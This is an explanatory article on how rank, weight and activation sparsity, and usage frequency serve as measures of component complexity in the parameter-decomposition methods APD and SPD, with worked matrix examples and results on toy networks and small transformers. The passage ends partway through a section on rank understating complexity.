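# Rank, sparsity and usage frequency as measures of how complex a neural network component is

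## What rank, sparsity and usage frequency measure

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights, but people can learn almost nothing from reading them about how the network computes its outputs. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work this out by finding parts of a network that people can study one at a time. One recent approach is parameter decomposition, in which researchers split the weights into a sum of parts, hoping that each part carries out one piece of the network's computation.

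Splitting a neural network into parts is only useful if each part is simpler than the whole network. Researchers have no measure of simplicity that captures how much computation a part does, so they use rank (the number of independent directions in which a part can produce output), sparsity (the number of parts or weights in use), or usage frequency (the share of inputs on which the network needs the part). Each has an exact definition but measures something narrower than the amount of computation.

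### Matrices and their pieces

Most of a network's weights are in matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers (a vector) by a matrix to get another vector, then usually applies a simple non-linear function to each entry. A common one is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The vectors that pass from layer to layer are the network's activations.

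The matrix W with rows (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1) turns three input numbers into two output numbers. The input (1, 0, 0) gives (1, 0), the input (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 1), and the input (0, 0, 1) gives (1, 1).

The simplest kind of matrix is an outer product of two vectors u and v, in which the entry in row i and column j is the i-th number of u times the j-th number of v. It multiplies u by how far the input points along v, so every output lies on a single line. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can output, so an outer product has rank one. W has rank two because its outputs fill a plane. Equivalently, the rank is the smallest number of outer products that add up to the matrix.

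Every matrix has a standard split of this sort, the singular value decomposition. It is a sum of outer products of unit-length vectors, with all the input directions at right angles to one another and all the output directions too, and a positive number in front of each product. Those numbers are the singular values. W has two of them, √3 (about 1.73) and 1, and the pieces that belong to them are

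- A, with the rows (½, ½, 1) and (½, ½, 1);
- B, with the rows (½, −½, 0) and (−½, ½, 0).

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, so a singular value of 0.001 adds as much to the rank as one of 1.73. This makes rank awkward to use on trained weights, because hardly any of their singular values are exactly zero.

W can also be split by column. C1 holds the first column and zeros elsewhere, and C2 and C3 do the same for the second and third columns. Each piece has rank one and the three add up to W, although W has only rank two. If the three inputs arrive one at a time, this three-piece split is better because each input involves only one piece, whereas (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) each involve both A and B.

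W is also a small example of superposition, in which a network stores or computes more things than it has dimensions or neurons by overlapping them. Three inputs share two output dimensions. The output (1, 1) might come from the third input alone or from the first and second together, but this ambiguity does little harm as long as the first and second seldom occur together. To allow for superposition, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lets the number of rank-one pieces, called subcomponents, exceed the number of rows or columns of the matrix. The follow-up, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), decomposes a small language model of 67 million weights. Some of the model's matrices are 768 by 3,072, so their rank cannot exceed 768, but the method starts with 3,072 subcomponents for each.

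### When does the network need a part?

The test is ablation, which means removing a part, wholly or partly, and checking whether the output changes. Researchers do this by multiplying the part by a number between 0 and 1, where 0 removes it completely. On the input (1, 0, 0), removing C2 and C3 from W does not change the output, but removing C1 does.

Whether W needs a piece on a given input can depend on which other pieces are removed with it. On the input (1, 1, −1), C1 contributes (1, 0), C2 contributes (0, 1) and C3 contributes (−1, −1), so the contributions cancel and the output is (0, 0). Removing all three pieces together leaves the output unchanged, but removing any one alone makes it wrong. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), the paper that started this line of work, uses a strict rule under which a piece is inactive on an input only if one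 can remove the inactive pieces to any degree and in any combination without changing the output. Under that rule, W needs all three pieces on this input.

Requiring that the unused parts be removable in any combination rules out a decomposition that works as a lookup table. Such a decomposition could contain a separate small network for every example in the dataset, each giving the right answer on its own example, plus one filler part that makes the sum equal the original weights. Each example would then need only one part, but the parts would have no relation to how the original network works. This decomposition fails the requirement because leaving in some of the unused parts changes the answer.

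Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey turned the rule into a number, the causal importance of a subcomponent on a given input. It is the smallest factor by which one can scale the subcomponent without changing the output. A value of 0.3 means that any factor from 0.3 to 1 is harmless, while 0 means that the subcomponent can be removed entirely and 1 means that it must be left as it is. Checking every combination directly is impossible, so they train additional small networks to predict these values, and counts of "parts in use" in this literature are therefore based on predictions.

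### Three demands, and why the third is there

Braun and colleagues set three criteria for a decomposition. Its parts, called parameter components, should sum to the original network's weights (faithfulness). The network should need as few of them as possible on any one input (minimality), and each should involve "as little computational machinery as possible" (simplicity). A parameter component is a vector in the space of all the network's weights, so it can include weights from several matrices. A subcomponent is a rank-one piece of one matrix, and a parameter component may consist of several subcomponents. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues lists the strict ablation rule as a separate, fourth criterion.

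Treating the whole network as a single component satisfies the first two demands. The component equals the original weights, so the sum is correct, and the number of components per input is one, which could hardly be lower. The ablation rule is also met, because there are no inactive components to remove. But this decomposition explains nothing, and only the demand for simplicity rules it out. Likewise, the objective that Braun and colleagues derive includes a constant that sets how heavily the complexity of the active components counts. When that constant is zero, all components merge back into the original weights.

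The opposite extreme is to treat every individual weight as a component. Each component is then as simple as possible, but the network needs an enormous number of them for almost any input, so the decomposition fails on minimality. A useful decomposition lies somewhere between these two extremes, and exactly where depends on how one scores simplicity. A poor score therefore changes which components the method finds, as well as misdescribing them.

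### Rank

A matrix with m rows, n columns and rank r has r(m + n − r) free parameters. It can be written as a sum of r outer products, which takes r vectors of length m and r of length n, or r(m + n) numbers. Many choices of vectors give the same matrix, because any invertible mixing of the r output vectors can be undone by mixing the input vectors. This mixing has r² free parameters, which we subtract from r(m + n).

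The formula gives 3,839 free numbers for a rank-one piece of a 768 by 3072 matrix. The full matrix has 2,359,296, about 615 times as many. This is the basic argument for using rank to measure simplicity, and it is strong for a single piece. It doesn't hold for the whole collection, because storing 3,072 such pieces takes five times as many numbers as storing the matrix they came from, so the saving has to come from looking at few pieces at a time.

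When a component spans several matrices, Braun and colleagues add up the ranks of its parts in each matrix. During training, they use a smooth substitute for this sum. The two later papers fix the rank of every subcomponent at one.

Rank has a longer record as a complexity measure in the theory of matrix factorisation. The standard problem there is to complete a large table from a few known entries, such as the ratings that a thousand viewers would give to a thousand films. If a handful of tastes explain most of the ratings, the table has approximately low rank. At rank 5 it has 9,975 free numbers instead of a million, and a small share of the ratings may be enough to recover the rest. One can also complete the table by training a network without any non-linear steps, whose layers multiply together to give the table. Theorists found that gradual training from very small starting weights tends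 to produce low-rank tables even when nothing in the set-up limits the rank. They first conjectured that training minimises the sum of the singular values, but later evidence suggested that it minimises the rank itself.

But the setting is linear, so a stack of matrices is equivalent to a single matrix, and its rank describes the whole function. This is no longer true with a ReLU between two layers. A first layer of rank one computes a single number from the input, but it can feed that number to thousands of ReLUs with different thresholds, and a weighted sum of their outputs can trace a curve with thousands of bends.

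### Sparsity of activity and sparsity of weights

The word "sparse" refers to two unrelated properties. Activation sparsity, usually written L0, is the number of components or features active on one input. It varies by input, so papers report an average. Weight sparsity is the share of individual weights that are exactly zero, and it is fixed after training.

In their language model, Bushnaq and colleagues found an average L0 of 205 subcomponents per token position (a token is a word or a piece of one), out of roughly 10,000 that the decomposition uses at all. The averages for the four layers range from 19 to 92. A count like this means little without the accompanying error. When they ran the model on only the subcomponents with an importance above zero, its prediction loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

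L0 also counts every part as one unit, whatever its size. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the description with fewer objects only on the assumption that the objects contain similar amounts of machinery. They faced this problem when comparing their subcomponents with the units of transcoders, which are wider, sparsely active replacements for a network's layers. A unit in one type of transcoder writes to several layers, while a subcomponent belongs to one matrix, so they reported the comparison under three ways of counting, including the total number of active weights. Older work on circuits, meaning small sub-networks that suffice for one task, instead counts the nodes or edges in a graph of the network.

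Weight sparsity and rank can give opposite results about how complex a matrix is. The 768 by 768 identity matrix, which copies its input, is 99.9% zeros but has the highest possible rank. A matrix of the same size filled with ones has no zeros and a rank of one. The two measures can differ this much because weight sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates and rank does not. Rotating the input and output directions removes most of the zeros but leaves the singular values, and therefore the rank, unchanged.

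### Usage frequency

The usage frequency of a component is the share of inputs on which the network needs it. For a language model, each token position counts as one input, so the usage frequency over a batch of B texts with T positions each is the number of positions where the component's causal importance is above zero, divided by B times T. If the inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are equally common, the two ways of splitting the small matrix W compare as follows.

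| Piece | Rank | Weights that are zero | Inputs that need it | Usage frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 of 6 | all three | 100% |
| B | 1 | 2 of 6 | first and second | 67% |
| C1 | 1 | 5 of 6 | first | 33% |
| C2 | 1 | 5 of 6 | second | 33% |
| C3 | 1 | 4 of 6 | third | 33% |

Rank does not distinguish any of these pieces, but usage frequency does. The usage frequencies of all the components add up to L0, the average number in use per input, because both come from summing the same table of components against inputs, in a different order. L0 is 1.67 for A and B together and exactly 1 for the three column pieces. In the language model, 205 subcomponents in use out of about 10,000 means that the average subcomponent is used at about 2% of positions. But the same L0 could come from 205 subcomponents used at every position or from thousands used occasionally, and these would be very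 different decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty on frequency for a similar reason.

Unlike rank, frequency also depends on the data. If the third input makes up half of the dataset, the frequency of C3 rises from 33% to 50%, even though the weights stay the same.

### What "complexity" might mean

People who call one part of a network simpler than another may mean that it takes fewer bits to store, fewer operations to run, or less effort to describe what it computes. A rank-one piece of a 768 by 3072 matrix is simpler than the full matrix in both of the first two senses. At 16 bits per number, the piece takes about 61,000 bits to store, compared with 38 million for the full matrix, and applying it to an input takes 3,840 multiplications instead of 2.4 million.

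A part takes up the same storage whether the network needs it at every position or at one in a thousand, but in the second case it requires a thousandth of the computation. This saving exists only in a description of the network that skips the parts it doesn't need, because the network itself multiplies by the full matrix every time.

The effort of describing a component is harder to define precisely, and it need not increase with either of the others. A 768 × 768 identity matrix and a matrix of the same size filled with random numbers both have rank 768 (almost certainly, for the random one), and general-purpose code for multiplying matrices does the same work on each. The identity matrix can be described as "copies its input", but the random matrix probably has no description much shorter than a list of its 589,824 entries.

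Interpretability researchers mostly care about describing a network's computation rather than its weights. Bushnaq and colleagues' method searches for short descriptions of the weights that matter on a given input, but they want a short description of everything the network does with that input, including the non-linear steps. They call the first kind of description "merely a proxy measure" for the second, say they have no reason to think their combination of rank and frequency is the best proxy available, and leave a general measure of a subcomponent's computational simplicity as an open problem.

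## Low rank as the simplicity condition in small networks

Researchers first tried low rank as a simplicity condition in networks so small that they knew, or thought they knew, what the parts should be. In January 2025, Braun and colleagues introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which trains a set of parameter components under a penalty that stands in for rank. In June 2025, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced its successor, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD), which drops that penalty and fixes the rank of every component at one. The two papers decompose several of the same networks, so their results are directly comparable.

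### The ideal cost and the Schatten-p penalty

The simplicity cost that APD would ideally minimise is the summed rank of the active components. In symbols, the cost on an input x is

Σ_c s_c(x) Σ_l rank(P_c,l)

where P_c,l is the part of component c that lies in weight matrix l, and s_c(x) is 1 if component c is active on x and 0 if it isn't. A component with a rank-one part in one matrix and a rank-two part in another costs 3 on every input that uses it, and nothing on the others.

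Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can't minimise this cost directly. It changes each number slightly in whichever direction lowers the cost, but rank takes only whole-number values, so it has no slope to follow. Braun and colleagues therefore use the Schatten-p penalty, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values, each raised to a power p between 0 and 1. When p is close to 0, every nonzero singular value contributes about 1, so the penalty is close to the rank. For larger p, a singular value's contribution also depends on its size.

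The small matrix W from the previous section has singular values 1.73 and 1. With p = ½, its penalty is √1.73 + √1, or about 2.32. The table compares W with a rank-one matrix that has the same sum of squared entries, and with two shrunken copies of W.

| Matrix | Singular values | Rank | Penalty at p = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 1.73 and 1 | 2 | 2.32 |
| Rank-one matrix of the same size | 2 | 1 | 1.41 |
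| W multiplied by 0.9 | 1.56 and 0.9 | 2 | 2.20 |
| W multiplied by ¼ | 0.43 and 0.25 | 2 | 1.16 |

Between matrices of equal size, the penalty is lower for the one with lower rank, as it should be. But the quarter-size copy of W, which still has rank two, has a lower penalty than the rank-one matrix. Multiplying a matrix by s multiplies its penalty by s^p but doesn't change its rank. Training can therefore lower the penalty either by removing directions or by shrinking the whole matrix.

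Two other terms in APD's objective counteract shrinking. One measures how far the sum of the components is from the original weights, and the other measures how well the network runs on only a few components. For each input, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then keeps the components with the largest estimated effects, runs the network on their sum and compares the result with the original network's output. The researcher must choose the average number of components to keep, k, in advance.

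### Five features in two dimensions

The simplest test network compresses five inputs into two dimensions and is trained to reconstruct them. It multiplies the inputs by a matrix with two rows and five columns, multiplies the result by the transpose of that matrix, adds a constant to each output and applies a ReLU. Most of the inputs are zero at any one time, so superposition causes little error, and the five columns of the trained matrix often point to the corners of a regular pentagon.

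The natural parts are the five single columns, like C1, C2 and C3 in the split of W. The singular value decomposition cannot produce them, because it gives only two pieces for a matrix of rank two.

Braun and colleagues compared each column of the matrix with the same column in whichever component matched it best. The cosine of the angle between the two columns averaged 0.998, which corresponds to an angle of about four degrees. In a larger version with 40 inputs and 10 dimensions, it averaged 0.996. The lengths matched less closely, with the components' columns averaging 0.893 times the length of the originals in the small network and 0.935 times in the larger one.

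Some shrinkage is expected, because the penalty falls as size falls. Braun and colleagues speculate about a more specific cause. Five directions in a plane can't all be at right angles to each other, so each input leaks slightly into the outputs that belong to the others. The reconstruction term favors components that reproduce this leakage along with the correct output, and they suspect that each component therefore learns small amounts of several columns. The components must still add up to the original matrix, so other components must contain whatever is missing from one, and this adds to the penalty only on inputs that make those other components active.

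If this is right, the components are not exactly rank one. Suppose a component contains its own column, of length 1, and a tenth of another column at right angles to it. Its rank is two, but its Schatten penalty at p = ½ is only 1.32, compared with 1 for a component containing only its own column. The trained components are close to the intended ones in direction but could still have twice the rank.

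The decomposition was also fragile. For the five-input network, Braun and colleagues had to estimate each component's effect from the gradients of the decomposed network instead of those of the original. This change did not help in their other experiments. They attribute the need for it to the strong interference in two dimensions.

### One hundred functions on fifty neurons

A harder example is a network that takes 100 inputs between −1 and 1, each nonzero 1% of the time, and must output x + ReLU(x) for each. It has only 50 neurons, each computing one ReLU. A fixed random matrix first maps the 100 inputs to a vector of 1,000 numbers. The neurons read from this vector through an input matrix and add their results to it through an output matrix, and the transpose of the fixed matrix then maps the vector to the 100 outputs. One simple solution would be for each neuron to compute the ReLU of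 one input, ignoring the ReLUs of the other 50 inputs. The trained network had a lower error than that, and it used several neurons for each input's ReLU.

Braun and colleagues decomposed the input and output matrices into 130 components, including 30 spares because components often "die" during training, meaning that no input activates them any longer. APD found a component for each of the 100 functions, and each component relied on the same neurons that the original network used for that function. They then removed half of the components at random. The output for a given input hardly changed if the matching component remained, but the error grew considerably if that component was among those removed.

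The errors in this test fell into two clusters, however, because some components also carried part of a second function. Removing such a component increased the error whenever the input for its second function was present. Some functions were also spread over several components, which Braun and colleagues attributed to their choice of k. On average one of the 100 inputs is nonzero, but they set k to 1.28 so that a batch would almost never contain more nonzero inputs than active components. A batch of 256 examples therefore has about 328 component activations but only about 256 nonzero inputs.

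Setting k to 1 reduced the spreading, but more components then performed two complete functions. Some batches had more nonzero inputs than slots for active components, and a component that performs two functions uses one slot instead of two. Such a component has a higher simplicity penalty because its two functions read from different directions, but the penalty was too weak to prevent the merger. Preliminary work suggested that forcing every component to have rank one might help. Splitting the 50 neurons between two layers and decomposing that network gave similar results, but more of the components represented two functions.

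Adding up ranks across layers may cause a separate problem. Braun and colleagues hand-wrote the weights of one network to compute four wavy functions, each with its own ten neurons scattered over the layers. APD was hard to train on this network over many runs. Even in their favourable example, some weights in the output matrices ended up in the wrong function's component. They suggest that the penalty may be too strong for weights that are alone in a layer, although the handwritten weights could also be the cause.

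The arithmetic of rank supports the first suggestion. The neurons in this network all write to one output number, so any selection of weights from one output matrix has rank one. If one component's weights in that matrix are all moved to another component that already has some there, the summed rank falls by one, even though the moved weights belong to a different function.

### A dispute over what the network computes

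Braun and colleagues built the 100-function network to test whether APD could separate functions that share neurons. They called the network's computation "compressed computation" and left open whether it was the same as computation in superposition. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* (2025), Bhagat, Molas Medina and colleagues concluded that it probably isn't. Stefan Heimersheim, who co-wrote the APD paper, supervised their work.

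They argue that the neurons can lower the total error by correcting leakage between inputs, a task unrelated to computing ReLUs. The leakage arises in the part of the network that bypasses the neurons, where a fixed random matrix assigns each input a direction in 1,000 dimensions. Random directions are nearly but not exactly at right angles, so when the network reads the outputs back, a little of every input leaks into the outputs for the others.

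Bhagat and colleagues separated the training objective into the ReLU task and the mixing of inputs. The network's advantage over the simple 50-function solution grew with the amount of mixing and disappeared when they removed it. The directions the neurons learned lay mostly in a space determined by the 50 largest eigenvalues of the mixing matrix. Weights that the researchers built from the mixing matrix alone, without training, reproduced the general pattern of errors but did not match the trained network. So the neurons seem to be correcting the mixing, although nobody has explained exactly how the trained weights do it.

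The critique makes the network a weaker test of APD. The case for 100 components was that the network computes 100 separate functions. If much of what the neurons do is a correction shared by all the inputs, it is less clear what the right components are. The critique doesn't show that APD misdescribed the weights, since the components did match how the original network used its neurons.

### High-rank components under a low-rank penalty

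The penalty can also completely fail to keep rank low. *Attribution-based parameter decomposition for linear maps*, a forum post, applies APD to about the simplest possible target, an identity matrix, which copies its input. The inputs point in every direction equally often, and the post varies the balance between reconstructing the output and keeping the components simple.

When reconstruction had little weight, APD spread the identity matrix thinly over all the components, so each one was small and had high rank. The few active components added up to only a fraction of the identity matrix and so reproduced the output badly, but their simplicity penalty was low. For example, dividing a ten-dimensional identity matrix equally among 100 components makes each one a hundredth of the identity matrix, with rank ten. At p = ½ its penalty is 10 × √0.01 = 1, the same as for a full-size component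 of rank one.

When reconstruction was weighted heavily, the active components reproduced the output well but still had high rank. APD used the same components for every input, so they could be merged into one. The author counted this as a success, because an identity matrix that copies inputs from every direction has no smaller parts that are needed at different times. The penalty did not produce low-rank components in either setting, but this was a fault only in the first.

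The penalty favors low rank only if the active components have to be reasonably large, which good reconstruction ensures. Without good reconstruction, shrinking the components is an easier way to lower the penalty than reducing their rank. The author's remedy is to raise the sum of the pth powers of the singular values to the power 1/p, then divide by the matrix's size, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The result is 1 for any rank-one matrix and greater than 1 for any other. For W at p = ½, it is 5.36/2 = 2.68, and shrinking W to a quarter of its size doesn't change it.

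With the modified penalty, the active components had visibly low rank even when reconstruction was poor. The post does not propose it as a general replacement, and the experiments used a single matrix with perfectly symmetrical inputs. It also describes a numerical problem with the original penalty. The slope of σ^½ is 0.5 at σ = 1 but 5 at σ = 0.01, and grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The steep slope is useful because it drives small singular values towards zero, but it makes training unstable once they are nearly there. Adding a small constant to σ before taking the power fixes this.

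### How SPD works with the rank fixed

APD has practical problems besides the penalty. Each component is as large as the full set of weights being decomposed, so 130 components take 130 times the memory. The results also depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a realistic network. Gradients give only a rough estimate of the effect of removing a component.

SPD instead splits each weight matrix into subcomponents, each the outer product of two vectors u and v, so it doesn't need to penalise rank. It still has to minimise the number of subcomponents the network needs on each input. A training step goes as follows.

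1. For each subcomponent, SPD computes how far the activations entering the matrix point along v. A small separate network takes this number and predicts the subcomponent's causal importance g.
2. SPD draws a random factor between g and 1 for each subcomponent and multiplies the subcomponent by it.
3. It runs the network with the resulting weights and measures how far the output is from the original output. Because this signal is noisy, it also does the same with one matrix altered at a time.
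4. It adds up g^p over all the subcomponents. This is the importance penalty, and without it the small networks could predict 1 for everything and make no errors.

Training then adjusts the vectors and the small networks to reduce a weighted total of the output error, the importance penalty, and the gap between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents. One random draw per step was enough because the draws cover many combinations over many steps.

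The random factors are how SPD enforces the rule that unused parts must be removable in any combination. Take the input (1, 1, −1), on which the contributions of W's three column pieces cancel. If the small networks predicted an importance of 0 for all three, a step might draw the factors 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5. The output would then be (0.4, −0.3) instead of (0, 0), and the error would push the predicted importances up. (A later method replaces the random draws with a deliberate search for the most harmful combination.)

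Unlike APD's penalty, the importance penalty doesn't push SPD to shrink a subcomponent's weights, because halving them doesn't reduce the subcomponent's importance. The predicted importances can be a little too low, but Bushnaq and colleagues argue that this matters less than shrinking the weights would, because an importance only limits how much of a subcomponent one may remove.

Splitting a subcomponent into two identical halves doesn't lower the penalty either. The network still needs both halves in full, so each has an importance of 1 and the total doubles. This is why the exponent p can be greater than 1 in SPD. In methods that penalise the activations of features, splitting a feature would lower a squared penalty, since two activations of 0.5 have a smaller sum of squares than one activation of 1.

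### The same networks again

Bushnaq and colleagues applied SPD to the networks from the APD paper. They used 20 subcomponents for the five-input network. Five each came to represent one column, and the other 15 ended up with negligible weights.

| Network | What was compared | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | Direction match | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| 5 inputs, 2 dimensions | Size ratio | 0.893 | 0.993 |
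| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | Direction match | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| 40 inputs, 10 dimensions | Size ratio | 0.935 | 1.010 |
| 100 functions, input matrix | Parts found | 100, some with part of a second function | 100, one per function |
| 100 functions, output matrix | Parts found | About 100, one per function | 50 pieces that act as one part |

The shrinkage has practically gone. Bushnaq and colleagues attribute this to the absence of any penalty on singular values. In APD, they argue, a component that pointed in the right direction but had shrunk would leave a gap in the sum of the weights that other components had to fill. The figures fit this explanation but don't isolate the penalty's effect, because SPD also replaced APD's gradient estimates, its fixed k and its method of switching components off. Nobody has reported results on these networks for a version of APD that changes only the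 penalty.

The two methods disagree about the output matrix of the 100-function network. APD divided it into roughly one component per function. SPD produced 50 subcomponents, many of which were active together even when only one input was nonzero. The SPD paper interprets them as a single component of rank 50 that transfers everything the neurons compute back to the main vector. It says the right answer was unclear beforehand, but now considers SPD's answer correct and attributes APD's split to a bad choice of k. It cites SPD's cleaner reconstruction, the absence of components that partly compute a second function, and agreement with then-unpublished theoretical work.

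SPD's settings also affect the decomposition. When the importance penalty had too much weight, SPD split the output matrix into about one subcomponent per function, as APD had. With too little weight, several subcomponents in the input matrix became active for the same function. Bushnaq and colleagues could recognise the first failure because many importances fell far below 1 and the reconstruction error rose. In a network whose components are unknown, researchers would have to rely mainly on such signs.

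The count of 100 in the input matrix is limited evidence, because SPD started with exactly 100 subcomponents per matrix in that experiment and could not have found more. The deeper networks provide better evidence. SPD started with 400 subcomponents per matrix in the two-layer network and found 100 for its 100 functions, and it started with 500 in the three-layer network and found 102 for its 102 functions. APD had struggled with anything deeper than two layers. However, the SPD results for these deeper networks varied with the random starting point, and the subcomponents in the two-layer network contributed slightly too much, for reasons that were not understood.

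Fixing the rank at one also means that someone has to group the resulting pieces into parameter components. If the output matrix really is a single part of rank 50, SPD can only describe it as 50 pieces. The individual pieces have no meaning, because many other sets of 50 rank-one matrices add up to the same matrix. The same thing happened on a smaller scale with an identity matrix inserted into another test network. Likewise, a mechanism that runs through several layers appears as at least one piece in each. In these small networks the groups were easy to see by eye, and Bushnaq and colleagues left a general procedure to future work, suggesting that it should follow the description-length argument behind APD.

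SPD still requires researchers to decide how complex a part may be, but they do so after training, when they choose which pieces belong together. APD was meant to settle this during training, through the balance between the rank penalty and the number of active components.

### SPD on small transformers

All of these networks take a single list of numbers as input, whereas language models are transformers, which process a sequence of tokens and use attention to move information between positions. In each attention layer, a query matrix and a key matrix determine how much each position draws on the others, and a value matrix determines what information it receives. Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted SPD to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

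Christensen and Smith's main change was to add a small attention step to the prediction of causal importance, so that the prediction can depend on the rest of the sequence. In a text about a river bank and then a bank manager, for example, the word "bank" occurs twice, and the second occurrence may matter much more for predicting what comes next. A small network that receives only the activations at one position may not reliably distinguish the two occurrences.

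The first network studied was a two-layer transformer that had learned a copying task. A special token appears once at a random place in the sequence and again at the end, and the network has to output the token that followed its first appearance. In the first layer, the position after the special token receives the information that it follows that token. In the second layer, the final position attends to that position and copies the token there. Researchers call the second-layer attention component that does this an induction head.

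SPD reduced the query and key matrices in both layers, as well as the first layer's value matrix, to one subcomponent each. These were mostly active at the positions expected from the two-step account. The second layer's value matrix used 11 subcomponents, with about five active on average at the position of the token to be copied. Christensen and Smith think it needs several because transmitting which of 128 possible tokens to copy takes a rank higher than one.

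In the paper's interpretation, all eleven subcomponents serve one step, copying the token's identity, which needs several directions because there are many tokens to tell apart. Measuring complexity by counting subcomponents would make this step about eleven times as complex as finding the token to copy, although both are single steps in the algorithm. The grouping problem therefore also arises in this network, whose algorithm is well understood.

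Running the network on its important subcomponents changed the output very little, but it noticeably changed the attention pattern in the first layer. The divergence from the original pattern was 0.385 in the first layer, compared with 0.002 in the second. The decomposition may need so few subcomponents partly because its first layer works somewhat differently from the original's.

Christensen and Smith then decomposed GPT-2-small, an early language model from OpenAI, on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and the other about Tiger Woods playing golf. With so few examples, most of the model is unused, and training can write new computations into the idle weights instead of revealing existing ones. To discourage this, they added tests that replace only a random selection of layers with their decomposed versions, so that a new computation could not rely on all of its parts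 being present.

They found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first layer's neurons were active only for parts of Kobe Bryant's name, and one only for "Woods". Suppressing the matching directions in the original model made the correct sport much less likely for that athlete and had little effect on unrelated examples. The suppression affected only recall from athlete to sport. After they suppressed the link from Woods to golf, the model still named Tiger Woods when they asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

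These experiments show that single rank-one pieces can carry recognisable content in a real language model. They provide much less evidence about how complex the model is, since the 96 subcomponents account for two sentences and another pair might need different ones. In 2026, Goodfire, the AI company whose researchers developed SPD, described the method as not yet applied to full language models.

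Counting active subcomponents can also leave out computation altogether. If an attention layer's query and key matrices have no active subcomponents, the layer still gives equal weight to every position and passes on the average, but this averaging adds nothing to the count. Christensen and Smith mention this as a reason for not comparing their figures with those from methods that delete weights.

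## Where rank gives the wrong answer

Rank can overstate or understate how complex a matrix is. A full-rank matrix may only copy its input, while a rank-one matrix may hold the weights for several unrelated operations. SPD and its successor require every piece to have rank one, so they can split one simple operation into many pieces or leave several unrelated operations in one piece.

### A full-rank matrix that only copies

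Bushnaq and colleagues tried SPD on a variant of the small networks that compress five inputs into two dimensions, or 40 inputs into ten. They inserted an identity matrix I between the compression and expansion steps, so the network computes ReLU(WᵀIWx + b). The network would compute the same function without I.

SPD recovered the columns of W about as well as it had without the identity matrix. It also split the identity matrix into two pieces in the small network and ten in the larger one, the fewest possible when each piece must have rank one.

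The network needs nearly all of these pieces on every input. In the small network, a piece of the identity matrix with input direction v is idle only when the incoming vector is at right angles to v. If the five columns of W point to the corners of a regular pentagon, no two lie on the same line through its centre, so each of the two pieces can be idle for at most one of the five inputs.

When only one input is nonzero, the larger network needs one rank-one piece of W and about ten rank-one pieces of the identity matrix. Counting active pieces therefore gives a complexity of about eleven, even though the identity matrix leaves its input unchanged.

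Bushnaq and colleagues ran this experiment to test for feature splitting, in which a method given more units divides one broad feature into several narrower ones. Methods that describe a layer through its activations can keep splitting a linear map like this almost indefinitely. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the small network's identity matrix and used two. APD failed to find the expected parts in either network.

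Grouping the ten pieces into one parameter component gives the right number of parts, since copying is intuitively a single job. But the component still has rank ten, which is the wrong measure of its complexity. Under APD's ideal cost, it would add ten to the total on every input that uses it.

Dividing a high-rank part into pieces also makes the ablation test stricter. When the network doesn't need a part of rank two, testing the whole part varies one factor between 0 and 1, while testing its two pieces varies two factors independently. This applies to adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), the 2026 method that Bushnaq and colleagues used on a language model, because it groups the pieces only after training. They say it is unclear whether this causes substantial problems, and suggest that later methods could group the pieces during training. Another option is to allow higher ranks from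 the start, as in Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, a related method described in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*.

### Four matrices compared

The identity matrix is an extreme case, but rank also gives odd results for other simple matrices. The table compares four 768 × 768 matrices and gives the number of multiplications that a program written for each particular matrix would need.

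| Matrix | What it does | Rank | Nonzero entries | Multiplications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Copies every number | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| Permutation | Copies every number to a new place | 768 | 768 | 0 |
| Random rank-one matrix | Reads along one direction and writes along another | 1 | 589,824 | 1,536 |
| Single-entry matrix | Scales one number and moves it to one place | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The identity matrix has rank 768, compared with 1 for the random rank-one matrix, even though applying the identity requires no arithmetic. The identity and the permutation have the same rank and the same number of nonzero entries, but only the permutation requires a list of 768 destinations to describe.

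Replacing rank with another function of the singular values, such as the Schatten-p penalty, doesn't help. The identity matrix, which copies its input, has 768 singular values, all equal to 1. So does any permutation matrix or rotation of the 768-dimensional space. A score that depends only on singular values therefore assigns the same complexity to copying as to a randomly chosen rotation.

Rotating the coordinates so that the first input axis lies along v and the first output axis lies along u turns the random rank-one matrix into one with a single nonzero entry, like the single-entry matrix. The random matrix is therefore more complex only if the original coordinates matter to the network. They do when the matrix feeds a layer of neurons, because each neuron applies its ReLU to one coordinate. In that case, the random matrix affects all 768 neurons, while the single-entry matrix affects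 one.

### One piece, two circuits

Rank can also be too low for the number of jobs a matrix does. Suppose that circuit A uses the piece u v_Aᵀ and circuit B uses the piece u v_Bᵀ, so that they read different directions and write along the same one. The sum of the two pieces is

u v_Aᵀ + u v_Bᵀ = u(v_A + v_B)ᵀ,

which is again an outer product of two vectors and so has rank one. The same happens when two pieces read the same direction and write along different ones. If neither the input directions nor the output directions are parallel, the sum has rank two and a limit of rank one would prevent the merger.

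For example, if u is (1, 0), v_A is (1, 0, 0) and v_B is (0, 1, 0), the merged piece has rows (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0). If the first input is nonzero only in French text and the second only in computer code, a researcher would want two pieces, each with one nonzero weight. But the merged piece has rank 1, the same as each of the two separate pieces, so its rank gives no reason to split it.

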